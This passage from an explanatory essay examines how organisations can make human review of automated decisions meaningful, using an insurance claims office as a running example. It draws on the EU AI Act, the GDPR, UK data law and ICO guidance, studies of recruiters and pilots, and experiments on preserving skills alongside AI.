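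The criteria can conflict. A decision may need careful checking because it is severe and hard to contest, but the available people may judge such cases less well than the machine. The organisation might then do better with a second, independent AI system as the checker, while people handle appeals and rare cases and practise the task. If it will need people to take over when both systems fail, it should also keep them involved in ordinary decisions.

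### Where to spend a hundred hours

Even when human review helps, there is rarely enough of it. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 drafted decisions and 100 hours of officers' time to review them. The officers could spend 36 seconds on every file, or they could spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 that look riskiest and leave the other 9,000 unreviewed.

Suppose also that 100 of the drafts are wrong and that half of these are among the riskiest 1,000. An officer catches 10% of errors when spending 36 seconds on each draft and 70% when spending six minutes. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare several plans.

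| How officers spend the 100 hours | Errors caught among the riskiest 1,000 | Errors caught elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds on every file | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Six minutes on each of the riskiest 1,000 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Six minutes on each of 1,000 random files | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Six minutes on each of 900 risky files and 100 random others | 31.5 | 0.4 | 31.9 |

Reviewing every file catches fewer than a third as many errors as concentrating on the riskiest files, although it sounds more responsible and would let the insurer tell its customers that a person had checked each decision.

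Carefully reviewing the 1,000 riskiest files catches 70% of the errors in them, while a quick look at every file catches 10% of all errors. The careful review therefore catches more only if those 1,000 files contain more than one seventh of the errors. If the risk ranking is no better than chance, they will contain only a tenth, and the quick look works better.

Differences in severity can also reverse the result. The concentrated plan misses all 50 errors among the other 9,000 files. If each of those errors did more than six times as much harm as an error in the risky group, spending 36 seconds on every file would prevent more harm in total. An insurer that ranks files by the amount of money at stake could overlook these more harmful errors, because a small claim may matter enormously to a poor family.

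Under the last plan, officers catch about three fewer errors because they spend 100 reviews on files that the system rates as safe. The insurer would learn little from a single round, since 100 such files contain about half an error on average. Over several years, it would learn whether the ranking is missing something. The reviews would also give officers the practice on ordinary claims that they need if they are ever to work without the system.

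MASAI used a milder version of the same idea. Radiologists still read every scan, and they read the riskiest 7% twice.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers build some of these measures into the system, and the organisation using it carries out others.

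The Article then requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. In general, it does not require a person to approve each decision. An arrangement like MASAI's, with more human attention where the risk is higher, fits the Article's wording better than a rule that someone must approve every decision.

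The EU AI Act makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Legislators set this requirement in advance, presumably because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

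Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

Many consequential systems fall outside the high-risk category, which includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but probably not the settling of household water claims. Even where the Article applies, companies must make the difficult judgement of what is "commensurate", because the term doesn't specify how many seconds a reviewer needs or how accurate she must be. Rules against token approval are meant to fill part of that gap.

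### Steps that may never be delegated

Proportionality allows a task to have no human participation if it is safe enough. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose that certain steps should stay with people however capable the machine becomes. Like Bainbridge, they doubt that people can watch a reliable system closely enough, so they build human decisions into the procedure.

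Their example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as interview transcripts into categories. They identify three steps that a machine may not take over:

- A researcher decides which concepts and background knowledge the analysis will use. The software refuses to run without a version that a person has signed.
- The AI may suggest categories, but a researcher accepts, changes or rejects each one.
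- Researchers discuss the finished categories with the people they studied, or with colleagues. The software can't start sorting the material until it has a record of this discussion.

A separate AI agent, which took no part in building the categories, then applies them to the transcripts.

Lehle and Kaesmayr call a step non-delegable if handing it over would destroy the standard that defines it. Their last example fits this definition well. If the purpose is to find out whether the people in the study recognise themselves in the categories, a machine's prediction of their answer cannot replace their answer. The decision to accept or reject a category fits less well, because the procedure guarantees that a researcher makes each choice, but not that she thinks about it. A tired researcher could accept every suggestion, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, and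 the software would still record a human decision each time. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design and make no claim about its effects.

The definition is also open to abuse. An association of radiologists could declare a mammogram reading valid only if two radiologists made it, which would make the results of MASAI irrelevant. To guard against this, the people who bear the burden of a reserved step should have some say in whether to reserve it.

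In the claims office, a hearing for a customer whose claim the insurer has refused may warrant human participation. She may want to put her case to someone who can be moved by it and has the power to change the outcome. Or she may prefer whichever procedure is most likely to get the answer right. The insurer could offer both an automated review within minutes and a meeting with an officer within days. If it told customers how often each option corrects a mistake, it would learn from their choices how much they value the hearing.

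## Making human participation visible

A customer who chooses to meet an officer relies on that officer having real influence over the outcome, but the officer may be wrong to believe that she has it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) found signs of this when they interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters all used generative AI in hiring and worked in eight sectors, including technology and healthcare.

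The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and many described AI as a help with minor tasks. But by their own accounts, AI had often done much of the work behind those decisions. One director's team recorded a conversation with the hiring manager, and Google's Gemini turned it into themes, interview questions and scoring rubrics that needed little further work. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the candidates that an AI tool filtered out. An AI agent approved 15% of candidates for a third recruiter, who sent them on to interviews "almost blindly". Others gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews. The full transcripts were available, but one recruiter said that people very rarely looked at them.

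Surati and colleagues call AI the "invisible architect" of these decisions. When a recruiter chooses between two finalists, AI may already have set the criteria, removed the other applicants and selected which parts of each interview she reads. One team missed an item that didn't belong in their AI-written rubric because it was around seventh on the list, and it distorted how they ranked candidates.

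The recruiter with the AI agent still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to. Someone who writes the instructions influences the procedure, but not what happens to a particular candidate.

The interviews can't show how often AI changed who got the job. A recruiter who reads an accurate summary may choose the same person she would have chosen from the transcript. The researchers also interviewed only people who already used AI, and relied on what they remembered. The study is good evidence that recruiters can underestimate AI's part in hiring, but it doesn't show that they hired the wrong people.

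### What each person needs to see

The claims officer needs to see the choices the system made before she opened the file. It may have put the claim near the bottom of her list, left two of the nine photographs out of its summary and classed the damage as a gradual leak. She can reverse these choices only if she knows about them. A line on the screen reading "2 photographs not summarised" would help her more than a technical account of how the system works.

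The insurer needs to know what she examined, what she concluded, how her decision differed from the draft, and how many other files she had to get through that hour.

The customer needs to know whether a person made the decision, what it was based on, and who can reconsider it. She has little use for a list of the documents the officer opened, and no use for a named contact who can't change the outcome.

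### Blame without control

Making only the officer visible could leave her worse off. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in her position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

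In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a different reading that misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging their actions without considering the instruments and managers they depended on.

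Elish makes the same argument about the crash of Air France Flight 447, where American news outlets focused on the pilots and gave less attention to the investigators' other findings. She is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, so the later conviction of Air France and Airbus doesn't refute her. It suggests, however, that a long investigation can correct a first impression.

Operators sometimes escape blame from the start. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

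People can also use the idea to excuse too much. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later asked whether the driver had been watching a show on her phone. If so, she deserves some of the blame, even though Uber had given her a job that people do badly.

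A claims officer who approves 300 draft decisions from an automated system every hour has 12 seconds for each. If a wrongly refused claim leaves a family without a home, a file that records only her approval makes her look like the person who decided. Adding the system's draft, the time she had to review it and her workload that day would show what her employer contributed.

### Human review as cover for a faulty system

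Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human reviewers can also protect institutions. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. His first objection is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. His second is that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency that could not justify letting a poor algorithm decide alone can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

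Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this justification and evidence before an agency could adopt the system.

Defenders of human review can answer that reviewers sometimes do the job well. Green himself describes a setting where staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and he discusses having people make their own judgement before they see its output. The radiologists in the Swedish breast screening trial decided against recalling most of the women in the AI's highest risk group, so they were not just accepting its output. This reply works for review that an organisation has carefully designed and tested, which Green also demands.

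Another reply is that having no reviewer can be worse than having a fallible one. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Suspected fraud or low customer ratings could trigger a suspension, and drivers got no warning. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Even a fallible reviewer could have listened to a driver who had an innocent explanation. That is a good reason to offer people a hearing, where they can supply facts the system lacks, but a weaker reason to have someone approve every draft, because the approver usually has only the information the system had.

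Green's alternative could also become a formality. An agency can write a justification that nobody reads and hold a public consultation that changes nothing. But he is right that an organisation that offers human review as a safeguard should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, rather than leave the people affected to show that they don't.

### Legal tests of real influence

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If any human involvement were enough to avoid the rule, an organisation could hire someone just to click "approve". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European data protection authorities closed this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017, which say that human involvement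 must be meaningful and "not a token review".

Organisations may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to state her case and to contest the decision.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to some companies that only supply a score. Previously, a bureau could argue that it merely calculated a number, while the bank could argue that its own employee made the decision. Rijo explains that since the judgment, the score itself can count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they want to withhold something as a trade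 secret, an authority or court has to consider that claim.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows more automated decision-making. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Other significant decisions may be solely automated if the organisation tells those affected about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

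The UK regulator, the ICO, sets out what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must assess every decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough. Helping to design the system doesn't count either, so the recruiter who felt in control because she instructed the agent would not meet the standard on that basis. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft in March 2026, and its November report *AdTech 3.0* still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

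Employers often misjudge their own position on this test. For its report *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who volunteered to discuss their recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that employers were using them to make solely automated decisions. In an example from the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every score, but he reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections can therefore be solely automated decisions, even though the same manager makes human decisions about other candidates.

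EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the ICO's guidance covers an "extremely narrow area" because it deals only with decisions that lack meaningful human involvement. Surati and colleagues similarly worry that the law will treat a hiring decision as human even if the recruiter conscientiously weighs every candidate against a rubric that AI wrote. The SCHUFA judgment covers earlier steps in the process, but it concerned a score for a particular person, so it may not apply to a rubric that an employer uses for everyone.

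### The claims officer under the UK test

The ICO's draft lists denial of insurance as one of the effects that can make a decision significant. Refusing to repair a family's only home would probably be significant, but a dispute over an $80 rug probably would not. The table shows how the draft applies to significant decisions in the claims office.

| Arrangement | Meaningful human involvement? | Reason |
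|---|---|---|
| She reads the file, then considers the system's recommendation | Probably | She weighs the evidence and can change the result |
| She approves 300 drafts an hour | Probably not | She can't assess a file in 12 seconds |
| The system sends its decision after 24 hours unless she stops it | Not for files she leaves unopened | Nobody assesses them before the decision takes effect |
| She reviews the riskiest 1,000 of 10,000 files | Only for those 1,000 | Checking some files does not cover the rest |
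| The system decides alone | No | No person takes part |

Concentrating review on the riskiest files can still be lawful in the UK and may be the best use of her time. But the insurer would have to treat significant decisions among the other 9,000 as automated and offer those customers the safeguards. An insurer covered by the EU's GDPR would also need one of the three exceptions. If an outside company scored claims for fraud and officers nearly always refused those with high scores, that company might also be responsible for an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

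Under the UK rules, nominal human participation can leave a customer worse off than open automation. The insurer must offer her the four safeguards if it admits that a machine refused her claim, but it may offer none of them if it presents the officer's glance as a human decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about making oversight possible, whereas these privacy rules depend on whether somebody exercised it.

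### Evidence of real influence

An insurer that must show its officer's influence might start with her *override rate*, the share of drafts she changes or rejects. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that she isn't paying attention. In the invented examples below, three officers override drafts equally often, and each override either corrects a wrong draft or spoils a correct one.

| Officer | Drafts that are right | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Override rate | Final decisions that are right |
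|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 98% | 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 99.6% |
| Inattentive, with a weaker system | 90% | 16% | 0.4% | 2% | 91.2% |
| Rejects one draft in fifty at random | 98% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 96.1% |

An officer who rejects drafts at random does more harm than good, because the system alone is right on 98% of claims. Requiring more overrides would not help. If every officer had to override 5% of claims, at least three of every five overrides would reverse a correct decision.

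*Time spent* is useful mainly for ruling out participation. Nobody can read a plumber's report, an invoice and a customer's statement in 12 seconds. But a reviewer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may be reading carefully or taking a break, and an expert may need less time than a beginner. Employers are also often responsible for short reviews. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in a University of Michigan news item).

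Edits show that someone changed the text, but they may have changed only its tone, and a record of edits can leave out important work. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI coding agents, then analysed discussions among developers on Reddit. Some developers put most of their effort into planning, and some passed part of the supervision to other agents. A log of edits would omit a developer's work on a good plan that needed no corrections, and it might attribute another agent's corrections to her.

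A *judgement recorded before the AI's output appears* comes closer to measuring influence. If the officer first writes "sudden leak, pay" and then refuses the claim after seeing the recommendation, the insurer can see that the system changed her mind. But without knowing the right answer, it can't tell whether the change was an improvement. She may also learn to enter a quick guess because the recommendation is one click away. If she and the system agree, both may be making the same mistake. Her first judgement also isn't fully independent if the system has already sorted the files or, as in the recruiters' case, written the criteria.

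The insurer could also *plant errors* by slipping drafts it knows are wrong into her queue and stopping them before they reach a customer. This tests whether she catches mistakes, but a few planted errors reveal little. If she catches six out of ten, her true rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The errors have to resemble real ones, because an officer who spots a misplaced decimal point may still miss a photograph that contradicts the plumber. An officer who rejected every draft would catch every planted error, so the insurer must also count the correct drafts she rejects.

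Planted errors are the best of these measures for the insurer's purpose, because the insurer knows the right answers. But they take effort to prepare, and officers who know about them may learn to look for them. The easier measures could help the insurer decide where to plant errors. For example, it could test officers whose reviews are implausibly fast.

### Credit for mathematical proofs

Mathematicians face this problem publicly because readers want to know who produced a result. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

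An author's name has traditionally both given credit and identified who will answer for mistakes, and AI separates these functions. Listing Claude as an author shows where a proof came from, but not which person will correct it. A company's signature identifies an organisation that can answer for the paper, but not who chose the problem or checked the argument. Crediting only humans makes a person responsible, but someone who typed in a question could appear to have discovered the answer unless the paper also describes what they did.

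A contribution statement could list separately who posed the problem, who or what found the main idea, who checked the proof and who can explain it. Readers need this to judge what the people involved understand, which matters to a university choosing whom to hire. They don't need it to decide whether a theorem is true, because they can check the proof or have a computer check it. The insurer's customer is in a weaker position because she can't check the officer's reasoning herself.

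A statement about AI use can be accurate and still leave out things readers might want to know. Surati and colleagues state that they used no generative AI to write their paper, but readers have to look in the methods section to learn that Zoom's software transcribed the interviews and a researcher then corrected the transcripts.

Readers may also think less of people who disclose that they used AI. Several recruiters in the study grew suspicious of polished applications, and one treated bold type as a possible sign of AI, even though all of them used AI themselves. If readers react to disclosed AI use in the same way, some authors will not disclose it. The figure for mathematics papers measures only disclosed AI contributions, so the true share of papers with such contributions could be higher.

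### Whether a record changes behaviour

Records have little effect if nobody uses them. The recruiters had full transcripts of their interviews but seldom opened them, and Bainbridge warned that even the person who keeps a log may not absorb what they write.

Visibility seems more likely to matter when somebody looks at the record and can act on it. An officer who knows that she may have to explain a refusal to the customer has a reason to read the file. A manager who sees that she had 12 seconds to read it can give her fewer files. People outside the organisation can also make it act, but slowly. The Dutch investigation of Uber followed complaints from 171 French drivers, covered the years 2018 to 2022, and led to a fine only in 2026.

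None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied how visible people's participation was. The insurer could run one by randomly assigning its officers to three groups. It would keep no extra record for one group, store a record of each review for another, and have a colleague discuss a sample of the records with officers in the third group every week. Mixing drafts that contain planted errors with correct ones would show which officers had become better reviewers. If only the officers who discussed their records improved, storing records alone would have done little more than document the reviews. The insurer would also have to count the time officers spend writing records, because it reduces their time for reading files.

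## Practices meant to preserve skill, and how well they work

A claims officer can be on record as having examined a file without having the skill to judge it. Her employer can try to preserve that skill by scheduling work without the machine, having her form a view before she sees its answer, changing the kind of help it gives, or assigning and testing work with skill in mind. Researchers have tested some of these practices, mostly in studies lasting minutes or hours.

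### Scheduled work without the machine

For more than a decade, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. It encouraged this in general terms in *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) and added detail in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The 2017 document advises that, when conditions permit, pilots should sometimes hand-fly an entire departure and arrival, and potentially the whole flight. The captain decides when, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and explains that pilots need the practice because, on average, they control the aircraft by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually take-off and landing.

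Airlines may ignore this advice, but US rules require them to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings, which the copilots of Air France 447 had never practised at high altitude.

The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of systems switched off. The combination matters because a pilot who turns off the autopilot but still follows the flight director and the moving map gets little practice at navigation, the skill that had faded more in the pilots Casner studied.

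The FAA advises airlines to avoid quotas such as ten hours of hand-flying a month unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. An employer can't know how much practice will preserve a skill without knowing how fast the skill decays. In the toy model of practice and decay, at the rates used earlier, people must do two thirds of cases by hand to hold their skill at 0.8. If skill decays ten times more slowly, they need to do only one sixth.

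It is hard to tell how much extra hand-flying the advice has produced. Airlines don't share their policies publicly, the U.S. Department of Transportation explained in a 2021 notice about a survey of airlines. In a later survey of just over twenty airlines around the world, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying on ordinary flights, and that pilots avoid it because a small deviation might show up in the airline's flight data. Less experienced pilots tended to practise less than experienced ones. About 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand.

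Experiments have tested much shorter spells of manual work. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people in a flight simulation steer and manage fuel themselves while watching over a computer that monitored the engines. Every group caught few of the computer's failures over the first 40 minutes. Some people then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and after handing it back they caught significantly more failures. Detection improved both when everyone in a group took over and when only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so.

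Later results are less clear. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) also returned a monitoring task to people halfway through and found no significant effect. However, their 60 participants were spread over several groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues found in 2021 that people watching perfectly reliable automation looked at it less and less over 90 minutes, and that planned manual sessions greatly reduced this decline.

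*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. Adaptive automation improved safety-related measures, such as situational awareness and handling of failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term, but two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, because the machine had handled the critical parts.

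These experiments can therefore show, at most, that monitoring improves. Ten minutes with the engine readings may remind people what normal looks like and so restore their current picture of the process, which Bainbridge distinguished from skill. It doesn't follow that someone who takes over for ten minutes a day could still do the whole job unaided after five years. The Japanese colonoscopy study provides the closest evidence on lasting skill, but it didn't compare the doctors who alternated with any who used AI every time.

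### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer can get some practice on every file if the system hides its recommendation until she has entered her own decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions* in *To Trust or to Think*. These designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it. Among 199 participants, the designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

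Rejecting bad advice doesn't necessarily build or maintain skill. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured how much people learned while making decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but did not learn. Those who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, made better decisions and also learned. Perhaps people have little reason to study an explanation once they know the answer. A claims system could apply this finding by showing the officer that the policy excludes gradual leaks and that the plumber found corrosion, then leaving the officer to draw the conclusion.

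Those results concern people learning something new. An experienced officer may need only practice making decisions, which she gets by judging first. None of these experiments followed experts long enough to test this.

Newer results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of attempting a problem before the AI answers. The trial across 19 universities had favourable results, but it did not compare tools that made students try first with otherwise identical ones that answered at once. Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions, a milder way to make people reflect. But Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, conclude from the wider research that such designs can reduce overreliance, while getting people to rely on AI to the right degree is much harder.

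Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest requiring experts to write a detailed rationale for a decision or list the ways it might go wrong. They warn that people who face such demands too often will start approving by habit, so a system should require more effort only when a case is uncertain or unusual. The proposal has not been tested in a trial.

The main drawback of entering a first judgement is the time it takes. If it adds three minutes to a file and an officer handles 40 files a day, it adds two hours to her day's work. Doing it for one file in ten takes 12 minutes and still gives her four full decisions a day to practise on.

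### Hints and gradual withdrawal

A system can also hold back part of the answer. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, a tutor that gave hints largely prevented the harm done by an open chatbot. According to research cited by Maier and colleagues, withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the system more, and users can switch to an unrestricted assistant if one is available. In older tutoring software, students who kept requesting hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less.

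Many designs also reduce the help as the learner improves. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the tasks a person can do with help but not yet alone. A trainee claims officer might begin with a template listing every question to ask about a leak, then get only the headings, then a blank page. Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar for junior staff, with the AI withdrawing its templates as the staff show they can manage. Johnson's meta-analysis contains no evidence on whether this works over the long term.

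A system that withdraws help when a trainee is ready needs regular samples of the work he does alone. If it relies on the quality of assisted work, a trainee who copies well will look ready long before he is.

Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, apply Vygotsky's idea to a person's choices about AI. They sort tasks into those the person can't do even with help, which AI may do for her; those she can already do alone, which she may delegate and then check; those she could do with some help from AI; and those that require a human mentor or human judgement. This is useful advice for a beginner, who might otherwise delegate the tasks that would teach her something. It is riskier for an expert, because it lets her delegate the tasks she does well. If she delegates all of them for years, she may lose the skill that made delegating them safe, so she would have to test herself and sort the tasks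 again from time to time.

### Feedback on how people use AI

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues tested a less restrictive remedy. People could get any answer they asked for, but they received feedback on how they were using the AI. The researchers call this *metacognitive* feedback, after metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking. The 704 participants were adults in the UK recruited online. Each practised on ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after every problem, and then took a six-problem test without AI.

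The AI assistant gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request. After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problems. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. People in the reward groups earned points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had used no AI or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

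| Group | People | Practice problems with a request for the complete answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | None possible | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The two AI groups that got feedback had higher odds of solving a test problem than the two that didn't (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). Their raw scores were between five and six percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.030), but the confidence interval just includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

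Feedback did not make practising with AI clearly better than practising without AI. The gap between 67% and 65% is well within what chance would produce. There was also little harm for feedback to prevent, because the AI-only group did not do significantly worse than the group without AI.

Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask for a complete answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment mainly wanted answers. Maier's participants, unlike Liu's, also knew from the start that they would take a test alone. If either explanation is right, employers could get much of the benefit just by changing a default or announcing a test.

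It is less clear how the feedback worked. People who got it were about as likely as the AI-only group to request at least one complete answer (38% against 39%). But after requesting one, people requested the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% of the time without it. Feedback did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. The messages may instead have interrupted a habit or made people feel watched.

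The reward did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. People in the reward-only group sought help on about a quarter fewer problems than those in the AI-only group, so the points seem to have discouraged people from using the assistant in general. An employer that penalises staff for using AI could get the same result.

The paper's title mentions deskilling, but it tested people immediately after ten practice problems, so it measured learning in a single sitting. Nobody knows whether people would still read such messages after six months. Maier and colleagues suggest sending them less often. For example, a message could tell a student that the assistant has solved five problems of the same kind for her that week and offer practice on the step she keeps handing over.

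### Skill checks and protected work

An employer can check whether these practices work by testing how well people perform without automation. Airlines have long used such tests, but according to the FAA's 2022 guidance, pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their skill at anything else. The guidance recommends adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. An insurer's test should likewise include kinds of claims that officers have not rehearsed.

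A short test is an imprecise measure of one person's skill. If an officer gets 40 out of 50 old claims right, her true rate could be from about 67% to 89%, so an eight-point fall the following year might be due to chance. If 20 officers take the test, their average is accurate to within about three points, which is enough to show a decline in skill across the office.

Such checks detect a loss of skill, but no one has tested whether they also prevent it, although preparing for a test is a form of practice. They could backfire if staff fear the results, as happened with the pilots who avoid hand-flying. An insurer could reduce that risk by using the results to decide who needs training and keeping them out of pay reviews.

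Trainees need work as well as tests, and an efficient system may leave them no work. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding a *developmental objective* to the software that divides work between people and AI. The software would track each junior employee's skills and assign her tasks at the edge of what she can do. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI system work. They also suggest occasionally giving experts tasks that the AI would do more efficiently, solely to maintain the experts' skills.

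Tomašev and colleagues give no formula, but the idea amounts to choosing whoever has the highest total of

value of the result − cost + *w* × learning,

where *w* is the weight that the employer gives to learning. Suppose the system can settle a claim for $2, and a trainee with a supervisor can settle it equally well for $40. With *w* at zero, the trainee never gets a claim. He gets this one only if the employer values what he would learn from it at more than $38. The trainee's claims become harder to justify as the AI gets cheaper or more accurate, unless the employer raises the weight.

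Employers may not want to invest in skills that workers can take elsewhere. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms often invest too little in such skills, and software that gives weight to learning doesn't change that incentive. A professional body or regulator could require a minimum amount of unaided work during training, which would at least spread the cost over all employers. No trial has measured how either the software or such a minimum affects juniors' skills.

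### Who bears the cost of practice

When officers practice on real cases, some people can get worse service. Suppose officers working alone are right on 84% of claims, and the office is right on 98% when it uses its system. If officers handle 500 of 10,000 claims alone each year to stay in practice, about 70 more customers will get a wrong decision. The practice benefits whoever has a claim on the day the system fails, rather than those 70 customers.

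Simulation avoids this. The FAA tells airlines to identify manoeuvres that pilots should practise only in a simulator. Old claims with known outcomes serve the same purpose and cost even less, and they let the officer see at once where she went wrong. But Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, told a training conference that simulators are very forgiving and lack real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. Closed claims have a similar limit, because the officer can't practise questioning a customer by telephone, when the right question may lead the customer to change her account.

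With *parallel reading*, the officer and the system both decide a current claim, and the officer does so without seeing the system's answer. If they agree, the insurer sends the decision. If they disagree, a second officer looks at the file before the customer hears anything. The customer should get a decision about as good as the system's or better, as long as the second officer doesn't simply side with a colleague. The insurer pays for the extra hours, and the customer waits a little longer.

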